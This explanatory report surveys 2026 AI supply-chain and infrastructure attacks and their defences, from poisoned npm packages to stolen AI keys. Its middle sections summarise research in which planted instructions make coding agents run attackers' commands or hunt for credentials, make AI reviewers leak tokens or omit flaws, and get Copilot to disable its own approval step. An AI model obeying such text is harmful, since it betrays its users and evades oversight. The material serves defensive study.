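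Two OpenAI employees' devices were among those infected. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware reached some of the internal code repositories these employees could open and took "limited credential material". OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had used the stolen credentials or accessed customers' data. The repositories contained signing certificates for its Windows, Mac and phone applications, so OpenAI replaced the certificates. Mac users had to update their applications by 12 June, having already had to update for a previous certificate replacement, whose deadline passed three days before the attack.

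After the Axios attack six weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun setting its computers to refuse very new packages and installing software that checks where packages come from. But it was introducing these measures in stages, and the two devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download, which is credible because the malicious versions were at most hours old when security companies identified them. OpenAI has not said how many of its other devices also lacked the settings at the time.

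### What would have stopped the attacks

**Pinned versions** are exact versions that a project names in advance so that the installer does not pick the newest. Pinning protected customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made server image, which specifies the version of each component. It would also have kept the poisoned Trivy out of LiteLLM's pipeline. OpenAI traced the Axios incident partly to its signing pipeline, where it had specified a component by a movable tag instead of an exact version.

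The Trivy case shows that the same version number does not always deliver the same code. Users who had chosen an old, trusted tag received malicious code when the attackers moved the tag to it. GitHub even displayed the word "Immutable" beside the poisoned tags. Pinning the hash, a long number computed from the code itself, is safer because altered code has a different hash. But pinning also keeps repairs out until somebody changes the pin. A company that pins everything and then forgets about it will end up with outdated software, like the year-old image library on OpenAI's forum.

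**A waiting period** makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. Outsiders found the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack within an hour, so even a one-day wait would probably have protected almost everyone. Of the measures, this one takes the least effort and would have stopped the most attacks. It might not have worked against the moved Trivy tags, because the attackers had backdated their code by years.

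Even if everyone waited to install new releases, malware could still be caught early, because security companies inspect releases without waiting for victims. Researchers from two of these companies contacted TanStack on the day of the attack. An attacker could write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period has passed, but inspectors would then have longer to find it in the code.

The bigger problem is that a waiting period also delays patches, so a company that waits three days to install every update stays vulnerable three days longer to the flaws those updates fix. It can make an exception for releases labelled as security fixes, but the fix that OpenAI's forum was missing had no such label.

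**Short-lived credentials** expire within minutes or hours. LiteLLM's publishing keys were permanent, so the attackers could steal them in one place and use them later from another. Dholakia and Jaff have since begun moving to temporary ones. Temporary tokens did not protect TanStack, because the malware was already running inside the release process and used the token immediately. TanStack now wants either a person to review each release or a check that it came from the expected step of the pipeline. Developers also have to revoke their permanent keys when they switch to temporary ones. Axios had set up temporary tokens for its main release line, but according to Datadog the older line still used a permanent one.

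After a theft, replacing every credential matters just as much. If the Trivy team had cancelled all of its credentials at once on 1 March, the attackers would have needed a new way in, and the attack might never have reached LiteLLM and Mercor. This is hard because a company has to know where all its credentials are, and cancelling them together can stop its own systems from working.

**Separate build machines** keep the steps of a pipeline apart. If LiteLLM had run its scanner and its publishing step on separate machines, the poisoned Trivy would have found no publishing keys. LiteLLM has since divided its pipeline into isolated environments for tests, scans and releases. Aqua says a similar separation protected its commercial products. It builds them on different systems from the free version of Trivy and updates them only after a security review.

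The separation has to cover everything the steps share. TanStack's developers had deliberately kept the job that tested strangers' code apart from jobs with more permissions, but they overlooked the cache the jobs shared. OpenAI's two infected devices had access to repositories that held signing certificates. If OpenAI had kept those certificates only on a machine used solely to sign finished applications, the malware could not have reached them from an employee's device.

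## How does programming with AI create new ways in?

Pinned versions and waiting periods work only if somebody controls what enters a project. Coding agents now decide much of what does. They pick packages, write and run code, and in some companies also review changes people propose.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written had risen from almost nothing to about 90 per cent. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged experiments, so the paper treats its results as an upper bound for the industry.

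The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total also tripled, these figures imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Human review was already thin before the change. In early 2025 reviewers commented on only about 39 per cent of pull requests, and by April 2026 on 21 per cent. At both times people approved roughly half of all pull requests without commenting. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but the records cannot show how many.

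Developers did not start undoing merged changes more often, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about security, because developers undo a change when something has broken, and a program with a hidden vulnerability or a back door planted by an attacker usually keeps working.

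### From a text file to a command

Many projects include a rule file, which tells coding agents in plain text how the team names things or which tests to run. Programmers copy these files from each other, so an attacker can publish a malicious one for them to copy.

Suppose Ines, the engineer at the imaginary company Larch, downloads a project template with such a file. The file has twenty sensible lines and one from the attacker, phrased as routine housekeeping to do before any other work. Ines opens the project and asks her agent to add a search box. Her agent combines a language model with an ordinary program that collects text for the model and acts on the model's output. The program joins the rule file and Ines's request into one stream of text. The planted line works as a prompt injection, causing the model to make the housekeeping its first step and write a command for it. The program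 then runs the command under Ines's account, so the command can open every file and use every key that she can.

A scanner that looks for malicious programs would have found only prose in the template. The attacker also did not need to know how Ines's laptop was organised, because the agent could work that out.

In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIShellJack, a system that tests how often planted instructions make AI programming tools run an attacker's commands. They put 314 such instructions, covering 70 known attack techniques, in rule files. They then opened five real software projects in two popular tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, gave each tool a normal task and recorded the commands it ran. The attacks' success rates ranged from 41 to 84 per cent. When a planted instruction asked for cloud credentials, one agent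 started to search the whole disk, found this too slow and switched to the user's home folder.

Those tests used models from 2025, and newer ones refuse explicit orders of this kind more often. An attacker can instead hide the order in an example. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with skills, which are packages of instructions and sample code that teach an agent a job, such as editing presentations. Anyone can publish a skill, and one public marketplace lists more than 630,000 without requiring a security review. The researchers placed malicious code in the samples and gave the agent an ordinary task, expecting it to copy the samples into its own work.

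They tried 1,070 poisoned skills on eight combinations of agent and model. Between 11.6 and 33.5 per cent got past the safeguards, but that includes cases where the agent wrote malicious code but didn't run it. The code ran in 2.3 to 27.1 per cent of trials.

The lowest bypass rate, 11.6 per cent for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, is low partly because 61 per cent of those trials ended in technical errors but still counted in the total. Among the trials that finished, about 30 per cent of the poisoned skills got through. However, every trial began with the poisoned skill already loaded, whereas a real attacker must first get somebody to install it.

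The program around the model made a large difference. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, ran the malicious code in 2.4 per cent of trials inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which has its own permission checks, and in 27.1 per cent inside OpenHands, which relies on the model to refuse. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 2.3 per cent in Claude Code and 10.7 per cent in OpenHands. Only one skill ran on all three models tested in Claude Code. It changed the settings of Python's package installer so that the installer would also fetch software from the attacker's server, and each model treated this as normal setup.

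Scanning skills before anyone installs them is an easy remedy. An automatic scan of the code caught 90.7 per cent of the poisoned skills, and only 2.5 per cent got past both the scan and the models' refusals. A company can also keep a short list of skills that somebody has read.

### Agents that review strangers' code

In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 pipeline configuration files that call Anthropic's coding agent, 2,200 that call OpenAI's and 1,600 that call Google's. Many projects use these agents to review pull requests, including those from strangers. The agent runs on a machine that holds the project's credentials and reads text that anyone may have written.

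In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested such pipelines on real GitHub projects. Their system creates a temporary project, submits a hostile contribution, lets the agent respond and then checks what happened to the project. Of 14 attacks that worked on real pipelines, one well-known simulated test missed 10 and two others missed all 14, mainly because the simulations lacked the files and credentials that a real build machine contains.

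The researchers tried eleven attacks in five pipelines that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a smaller company, Cline. In every case the agent ran without a person's approval. At least one serious attack succeeded against each company's agents.

When the researchers put an instruction in the description of a pull request, six of the nine models they compared ignored it every time. When they put the same kind of instruction in a configuration file, which a project's owners use to tell the agent how to behave, it worked on seven of the nine, all except Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The pipeline copies the proposed files onto its machine before the review begins, and the agent's program treats the configuration file as the owners' instructions, although nobody has accepted the change yet. This attack takes only a few sentences of text, whereas the TanStack attackers had to get their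 own code to run in the project's pipeline.

Some of these attacks made the agent publish an access token in its review. Another made it leave a security weakness out of the review. The researchers submitted a security component with a deliberate weakness, along with a configuration file saying that a separate team checked that kind of code. Claude reported some unrelated issues but not the weakness, which it had flagged when the file was absent. An attack like this leaves little trace because the agent runs no suspicious command and sends nothing out. It is directly relevant to companies that have moved review from people to AI.

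Isbarov and colleagues then measured several defences on five ordinary review tasks and nine attacks:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks that still worked (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Stop saving the access token on the build machine | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the commands the agent can run | 4 | 5 |
| Delete instruction files from the proposed change | 4 | 3 |
| All three measures | 4 | 2 |
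| All three, and review only trusted authors' changes | 3 | 0 |

Every project can adopt the first measure, which takes one line and is free. The zero in the last row comes from refusing automatic review to strangers, which would not help against an intruder who has taken over a trusted account. Hacktron had such an account when it opened a pull request inside OpenAI. A maintainer can also approve each run by hand, but if he approves a hostile one, the agent is as exposed as before. The researchers ran each attack only five times, so one that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43 per cent.

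### Forged comments and false error messages

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an attacker can trick an agent even when a developer has told it to follow only the advice of a project's maintainer. When an agent fetches an online discussion, it receives each comment as structured text, with the author's name in one field and the comment in another. The attacker posts a comment whose text imitates the end of that comment and the start of a new one under the maintainer's name. Software that follows the format exactly would read this as one comment, but the model often reads it as two and runs the command recommended in the fake one.

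The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three normally ask the developer before running a command, but in this attack the agent tells the developer that the maintainer suggested the fix, and Choi and colleagues expect developers to believe it. Developers could see the real author by opening the discussion in a browser, but they use an agent partly to avoid such checks.

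According to the same research, training against ordinary prompt injection has helped. In simulated office tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.2 followed 0.2 per cent of 935 planted instructions but fell for 49.1 per cent of 108 attacks that used forged data. Forged data can mislead a model without telling it to abandon its task, so training it to reject strangers' orders does not address these attacks.

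The most thorough defence in the study tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that depend on untrusted text. It stopped all the forgeries, but the agent then completed only 36.5 per cent of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5 per cent. A lighter defence adds a random code to every field name, so an outsider cannot predict the names and imitate them. It cut successful forgeries to 28.7 per cent and left the agent almost as useful as before.

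Attackers can also use error messages, since a coding agent spends much of its time reading them and trying to fix the cause. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who controls one part of a shared project, such as a server that a colleague's program has to contact. They put the same malicious text in a project file, in a log, and in an error message returned after the agent's own action. GPT-5.4-mini followed it in 8.9, 35.6 and 93.3 per cent of trials respectively, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.2, 57.8 and 97.8 per cent.

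Those trials used a simple research program around the models. The commercial products blocked several openly dangerous requests, but many of those the researchers reworded as routine maintenance succeeded again. Overall, the attack worked in 61.3 per cent of trials on Codex and 58.7 per cent on Claude Code. General warnings in the agent's instructions hardly helped. Strict rules against particular operations worked better but also made the agents refuse legitimate work. Results from a tidy file test can therefore make an agent that debugs live systems look much safer than it is.

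### Approval, isolation and narrow permissions

The usual protection is to have the developer approve or reject the commands an agent proposes. This fails if an attacker can turn off the approval step. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes how planted text could get GitHub Copilot to edit its own settings file so that all its later actions were approved automatically. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring users to turn on automatic approval themselves.

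Liu and colleagues list a flaw in OpenAI's Codex among cases in which just opening a poisoned project could give an attacker control of the machine, often before any startup warning appeared. Maloyan and Namiot classify the flaw as command injection, a long-known vulnerability in which a program passes outside text to the operating system as a command. A patch can remove a flaw like this one or the one involving Copilot's settings file, but it can't remove prompt injection itself.

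Asking for approval also becomes less effective the more often it happens. A developer who has allowed fifty harmless commands in a morning is unlikely to study the next one. It makes more sense to let the agent run harmless commands in an isolated environment without asking, and require approval only for actions that reach outside it, such as publishing a package, using a credential or contacting an unfamiliar server.

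Isolation means running the agent in a container or a virtual machine that holds the project's files and little else. If Ines had done this, the housekeeping command would have found no keys, and with restricted network access it would have had nowhere to send any it did find. But the agent's code eventually leaves the isolated environment. With direct terminal access disabled, AIShellJack's attacks could still succeed by writing malicious calls into the source code, which the developer would run later, so new code needs to be tested in isolation too.

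Coding agents can also help an attacker who is already on the machine. In August 2025, attackers put malware in Nx, a tool that JavaScript programmers use to build their projects. The malware used victims' own AI tools to look for secrets. Permission settings inside the agent offer little protection, because malware running under the developer's account may be able to change them or read the files directly. Keeping long-lived keys off the laptop guards against such malware whether or not it can use an agent.

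### Packages that do not exist

Language models sometimes recommend a package that nobody has ever published. The name sounds right and the code around it looks normal, but the installation fails. An attacker can exploit this by asking a model thousands of programming questions, collecting the package names it invents and publishing malware under them on PyPI or npm. A developer who later gets the same suggestion and follows it will install the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

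Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem by generating 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. They collected 205,474 different invented package names. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open-weight models.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models and checked nearly 200,000 answers against the live registries. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best model in the earlier study had a rate of 3.59 per cent, so the leading models had made no visible progress in about two years, but DeepSeek's open-weight model now did as well as the commercial ones. Churilov tested the models without tools, and an agent that looks up each package before installing it should notice if the package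 does not exist.

All five models came up with 104 of the invented names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering just one. Few people seem to be trying this so far, as people registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of those carried malware, while others may belong to researchers or to people who reserved a name to protect it. Churilov's list of the 104 shared names was accidentally public during that time. People registered those names no more often than others, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

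This makes invented names a real risk but, on present evidence, a much smaller one than poisoned genuine packages. Weaker models may invent names more often. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined coding models that run on a programmer's own computer. An automatic checker flagged 179 of 823 package names as probable inventions, but only half of those were missing from PyPI. The other half existed but had suspicious details, and some were informal names for well-known libraries.

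A successful lookup therefore doesn't show that a package is safe. If an attacker has already registered the invented name, the lookup succeeds and the agent installs the package. A waiting period blocks a package published yesterday, but not one published months ago. It is safer to let agents install only packages that the project already uses or the company has approved, and to have a person approve each new one. Most projects add new packages rarely enough to make this manageable.

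### Flaws in the code that agents write

Models learn to program from human code, including its mistakes, so the flaw rate of AI-written code should be compared with that of human-written code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that studies based on security tests typically lack this comparison.

In an often-quoted early study, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of GitHub Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that they had chosen situations where security mattered. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites two other findings. Wessling of Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, more recently found that 45 per cent of AI-written samples failed security tests, with no improvement in newer and larger models. Schreiber and Tippe, academics who scanned 7,703 AI-written files in public projects, found a recognised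 type of weakness in 12.1 per cent. Veracode has a commercial reason to publish a high number, but the academic results differ just as widely. Rates are higher in tests built around risky tasks than in ordinary files. None of the three percentages measures how often people would have made the same mistakes.

SecureVibeBench is a set of 105 programming tasks drawn from vulnerabilities in 41 real projects. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the best tested pairing of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8 per cent of the time. However, the tasks are based on mistakes made in real projects, so they are probably harder than average for people too.

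*SWE-chat* (2026) examines developers' everyday work with coding agents. In 41 per cent of cases, the agent had written more than 99 per cent of the code that the developer saved to the project. Changes written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities, as counted by an automatic scanner, at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone and about 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together. Shared work therefore introduced them at only about 1.2 times the rate of human work. Developers who hand everything to an agent may be building different things from those who don't, perhaps prototypes where security is a low priority, so the agents may not account for the whole gap. A scanner's warnings also include flaws that no attacker could use.

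*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that people had introduced more than 75 per cent of the vulnerabilities in its sample. This seems to suggest the opposite, but it depends on how much of the code people had written. Relative to the amount of code each wrote, AI introduced more vulnerabilities than people did if people wrote 90 per cent of the code, but fewer if they wrote half.

The comparison in *SWE-chat* is the most useful for a company deciding how to work, and it supports keeping a programmer involved while the agent writes code. Automatic scanners can check any volume of the resulting code. A conventional scanner follows fixed rules, so a planted sentence cannot suppress its warnings as it can an AI reviewer's. But it mainly detects known patterns and would probably miss a design mistake, such as the sign-on error that Hacktron exploited at OpenAI.

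People can catch such mistakes if they have time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, both before and after a surge in AI-written code. Because careful review is so limited, a company does best to reserve it for changes to logins, permissions, build pipelines and agents' own instruction files, where one bad line can give an attacker access to everything else.

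## How can the servers and tools that run AI be exploited?

Careful review protects the code a company writes itself, but running a model also requires a lot of other people's software, much of it only a few years old. Suppose a lawyer at one of Larch's customers asks the chatbot to find a clause in a contract. Her question first reaches a gateway, a program that checks who is asking, tracks the cost and stores the keys to any outside AI services Larch pays for. The gateway passes the question to a model server, which has already loaded the weights onto the chips and uses them to compute the answer. A cluster manager assigns work to Larch's machines, and on each machine containers separate the programs that share its chips. If the model needs a contract from the law firm's document store, a connector logs in and fetches it.

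An intruder who takes over a server or tool that runs an AI model can often read users' questions, copy the model's weights or use the chips without sending the model a message. Most of the weaknesses that researchers have found in these new programs are long-known types of software flaw.

### Model files that run code

A file of model weights can be dangerous to load, even though weights are just numbers. PyTorch, a very widely used library for building models, long saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file lists steps for rebuilding an object, some of which can tell Python to find a function by name and call it, because Python can rebuild some objects only by running code.

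Pickle does not restrict which functions a file may name. An attacker can therefore add a call to a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will execute it while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. The file can still contain genuine weights, in which case the model works normally afterwards. If Ines downloaded such a model and loaded it on one of Larch's machines, the attacker's commands would run there with her permissions.

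Safer file formats contain no instructions for the loading program to run. The best known is safetensors, from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. A safetensors file starts with a list giving the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loading program copies into memory. An attacker cannot write an instruction such as "call this function" in this format. A malformed file could still exploit a bug in the loading program, as the picture did on OpenAI's forum, but that program is small and easier to check than pickle's open-ended instructions.

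Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's own loader has also blocked any step outside a short approved list by default. Programmers can turn this off, and older installations do not have it. Converting an old pickle file to safetensors requires loading it once, preferably on an isolated machine with no keys on it.

A model saved in a safe format can still be untrustworthy. Someone may have trained it to behave badly in certain situations, and its weights would look like any other model's. Some models also come with separate Python files that the loading tool offers to run, and a user who agrees takes the same risk as with pickle, because those files could contain malicious code. Attackers could also tamper with models by breaking into the site that distributes them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published after AI agents broke into the company's systems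 in July, reports no evidence of tampering with its public models.

### Copied code in model servers

A large model needs several processes, often on several machines, which exchange messages while they work on an answer. In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, examined how Meta's Llama Stack handled these messages. Llama Stack received them through a messaging library called ZeroMQ, using a function that accepts Python objects and passes whatever arrives to pickle. The connections did not require a login, so anyone who could reach the right port could send a message that ran commands on the server when pickle loaded it.

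Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that carries only data. The researchers then found nearly the same code in other companies' model servers. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces the similarity to copying. In SGLang, a free model server, the vulnerable file opens with "Adapted from vLLM". vLLM is another free model server that had the flaw. Modular, a software company, had borrowed code from both for its own server.

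The developers responded in different ways. Modular switched to another data-only format in June 2025. NVIDIA kept pickle but made its server accept only messages from holders of a secret key, which doesn't stop an intruder who has stolen the key. vLLM made a newer, safe engine the default, but anyone who kept running the old one stayed exposed. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang had made only incomplete fixes and Microsoft had not fixed the research project Sarathi-Serve.

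When programmers copy a file instead of installing it as part of a package, later patches to the original don't update their copy.

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but it is unclear how many servers attackers could have reached. Oligo searched for the greeting that every ZeroMQ program sends, and many of those programs have nothing to do with AI. It says only that some of the connections clearly belonged to working model servers. Its article demonstrates the attack on two products and does not describe any criminal use.

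### Ray clusters without a login

Criminals have exploited weaknesses in cluster managers for years. Ray is a free framework that spreads AI work over many machines. It runs programs that users submit, and until November 2025 the free version did not check who was submitting them. Anyone with network access to Ray's control page could interact with the cluster, according to *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), written for Ray's maker, Anyscale.

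Ray's maintainers did not regard this as a flaw, saying that Ray belonged in a "strictly-controlled network environment", where everyone who can connect has permission to run programs. Many users put it on the open internet anyway. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had taken over thousands of exposed Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets, and called this the first known campaign against AI workloads.

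A second group did the same on a larger scale in 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the attackers first sent harmless test jobs to many addresses to learn which clusters would run them. They then used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster, so they needed no further exploit to spread within it. The program used about 60 per cent of the processing power, presumably so that the owners would not notice, and shut down rival criminals' mining software. Hijacked clusters also searched for new victims, so the attack spread as a worm.

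One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and data that the intruders could access. Some victims stored model weights as pickle files. An intruder who could change one of these files could have attacked whoever loaded it next, although the researchers do not report that anyone did.

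The attackers kept their software on GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed their account on 5 November, and five days later they were using GitHub. When GitHub closed that account on 17 November, they opened another within two hours. Closing the accounts slowed the attackers down but did not secure any of the exposed clusters.

Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work for Oligo, put the number of Ray servers on the internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. That is an upper limit on the number of possible victims, since it includes decoys that researchers run to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or already hijacked.

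Because the maintainers disputed the flaw, they released no patch for it, so a company could install every update immediately and remain exposed. Anyscale has since added an optional login token, a shared secret that every machine and user of the cluster must present, in version 2.52.0, released in November 2025. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the token on by default for clusters on a single machine, and 2.61 does so for all clusters. In 2.59, a central command for starting a cluster by hand only warns the administrator if no token exists. In 2.61, it won't start until the administrator creates a token or turns the login off.

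The same November release fixed another flaw, which shows how little protection a private network can offer. Engineers often run Ray on their own laptops, where only programs on the laptop should be able to reach it. But a web browser is one of those programs, and it runs code from every site its user visits. Ray tried to reject browser requests by checking a label that browsers attach to them. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) reports that a web page can change that label in Firefox and Safari. The researchers who found the flaw combined this with a way to make the browser treat the attacker's site and the laptop as the same address. An attacker could then run commands on an engineer's laptop if she opened a malicious page or merely saw a malicious advertisement.

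CISA added this flaw to its catalogue of actively exploited vulnerabilities in August 2026, nearly nine months after the patch, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. A token would have blocked the attack even without the patch, because the web page could not have read or guessed it.

### Containers that share a graphics chip

AI developers and their customers rent many of their chips from cloud companies. To use expensive machines fully, a cloud company may run several customers' programs on one machine, each in its own container. A container has its own files and processes but shares the machine's operating system with the other containers. This lets it use less memory and start faster than a virtual machine, but it also separates customers less securely.

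Programs in a container cannot normally reach the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of an AI model's computation. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives them access. When a container starts, the toolkit sets up the connection by running small helper programs outside the container with high privileges. In 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found that a malicious container could make one of these helpers run the attacker's code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that this gave the attacker full control of the host machine. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that the attack took three lines of configuration and a malicious library.

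The attacker doesn't need a stolen password, because anyone who can rent space on a vulnerable service can start a container there. From the host, the attacker might read other customers' data and models. NVIDIA's notice, which The Hacker News (2025) quotes, lists data tampering, disclosure of information and denial of service among the possible effects.

Unlike the disputed flaw in Ray, this one has an ordinary patch. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists version 1.17.8 of the toolkit as the first with the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw's official record, includes a CISA assessment from July 2025 that found no exploitation, but CISA made it within days of the disclosure, when criminals had had little time to use the flaw. A cloud company can limit the damage from the next flaw of this kind by running each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine,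 which has its own operating system, though this is somewhat less efficient.

### Stolen keys and other people's bills

A gateway is valuable to a thief because it holds keys to several AI services. LiteLLM, the library that criminals poisoned in March 2026, is often used as a gateway. Another is OpenCode Console, from the makers of the popular coding agent OpenCode. A team stores its OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys in Console, and its members use the models through it without seeing the keys. This is better than emailing keys around, but it puts all of them in one place.

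On 16 October 2026 attackers got into an old part of OpenCode's Console service that the company was about to shut down. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), OpenCode said the attack affected 1.4 per cent of Console's users. The company's founder has claimed about 13 million monthly users for OpenCode as a whole, but Console is a separate service, so that figure can't be used to work out how many users were affected. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) notes that OpenCode had not disclosed how the attackers got in.

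Developers soon found charges on their accounts for AI use that wasn't theirs. Some reported charges of hundreds of dollars, and several reported more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they thought were stolen, and OpenAI returned the credits its customers had lost.

Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking. An AI company bills the owner of the key for the amount of text its models process. The thief can use the key or sell access to it. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking* describes sellers who run a relay between their customers and the victims' accounts. The relay spreads requests over many stolen accounts, so the service continues when an owner cancels one of them. The buyers pay far less than the normal price, or get text that the AI company would not knowingly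 sell them.

The trade began with keys that programmers had published by accident. Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4* (2023) describes a user who collected keys from public source code and shared them with a group of more than 800 people. He boasted of finding over 1,000 working keys after searching only about half the results. By then GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed secrets, had counted more than 50,000 OpenAI keys on GitHub.

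A year later Sysdig, the security company that coined the word LLMjacking, described criminals who stole cloud credentials from a server with outdated web software and used them to reach hosted AI models. Malware News' *LLMjacking* repeats Sysdig's worst-case estimate that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Google's investigators, who have since seen actual cases with over $100,000 of fraudulent charges in one day and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access.

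By comparison, renting the thousand-machine cluster that criminals hijacked through Ray would cost at least $8,000 a day. A thief with a key does not have to find or control any machines, because the AI company supplies the computing power. He can send as many requests as the account's limits allow.

OpenCode called the theft part of "a large-scale distillation attack", meaning that somebody wanted the models' answers to train a rival model. Stolen keys would suit that purpose, because a company that asks millions of questions from its own account is easy to notice and block, while the same questions spread over many customers' accounts look more like normal use. But experts who spoke to TechCrunch doubted the description, and OpenCode has not explained why it used it. Thieves reselling access to the models would cause the same unexplained charges. The AI companies could probably determine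 whether this was distillation by examining the requests, because distillation needs broad, systematic sets of questions, but they have not published such an analysis.

*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a suspected China-linked group ran models inside cloud systems it had already broken into. Spies who run their own copy of a model this way do so at the victim's expense, and no AI company sees their requests, so none can refuse the requests or close the account.

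Connectors also hold credentials, in their case for mailboxes and code repositories, as Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI showed. Attackers can misuse the same access through prompt injection, by planting text for the AI to read. No patch removes prompt injection, so the practical fix is to let each connector do as little as possible.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026. Criminals broke into its systems twice in October.

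Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026) reports that the attackers used an employee's credentials to enter Fireworks' internal network. From there they could read the environment variables of a limited number of customers' accounts. Programmers often keep keys in these settings. According to Fireworks, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks attributes the breach to a well-known criminal group that works for money.

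The second breach began on 23 October, when attackers got into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. They reached those machines the next day and ran their own program on them. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Fireworks had spent the weeks since the first breach replacing credentials, but this could not keep out attackers who came in through the provider. Fireworks has not named the attackers.

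Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had used Fireworks to sort its customers' AI questions into categories. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), Fireworks told its partners about the intrusion on 2 November, and Notion's engineers at first believed that it involved only synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that real records might be among the files, and on 8 November Notion had a confirmed list. The attackers had copied conversations from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces. Most of the records had no names attached, which limits the harm, but they contained everything people had typed, including any passwords pasted into a question.

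Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves took their names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers. Fireworks notified Uber on 9 October, before the second breach, so the thieves must have taken the data in the first.

The theft led to a software supply-chain attack involving Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool and rented computing power from Fireworks. An attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks, used it to find more credentials, and used those to publish a malicious extension. Cursor warned its customers on 30 October and says it blocked the last of the activity on 1 November.

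Fireworks' updated notice also lists some customers' model weights among the stolen material. Nobody is known to have taken weights in the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic. The weights stolen from Fireworks were probably from open-weight models that customers had adapted with their own data, since that is Fireworks' business, and not from a frontier model, though a customer may have paid a lot to make them. According to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, Fireworks thinks the attackers may have wanted to sell access to language models, in which case the weights may not have been their main target.

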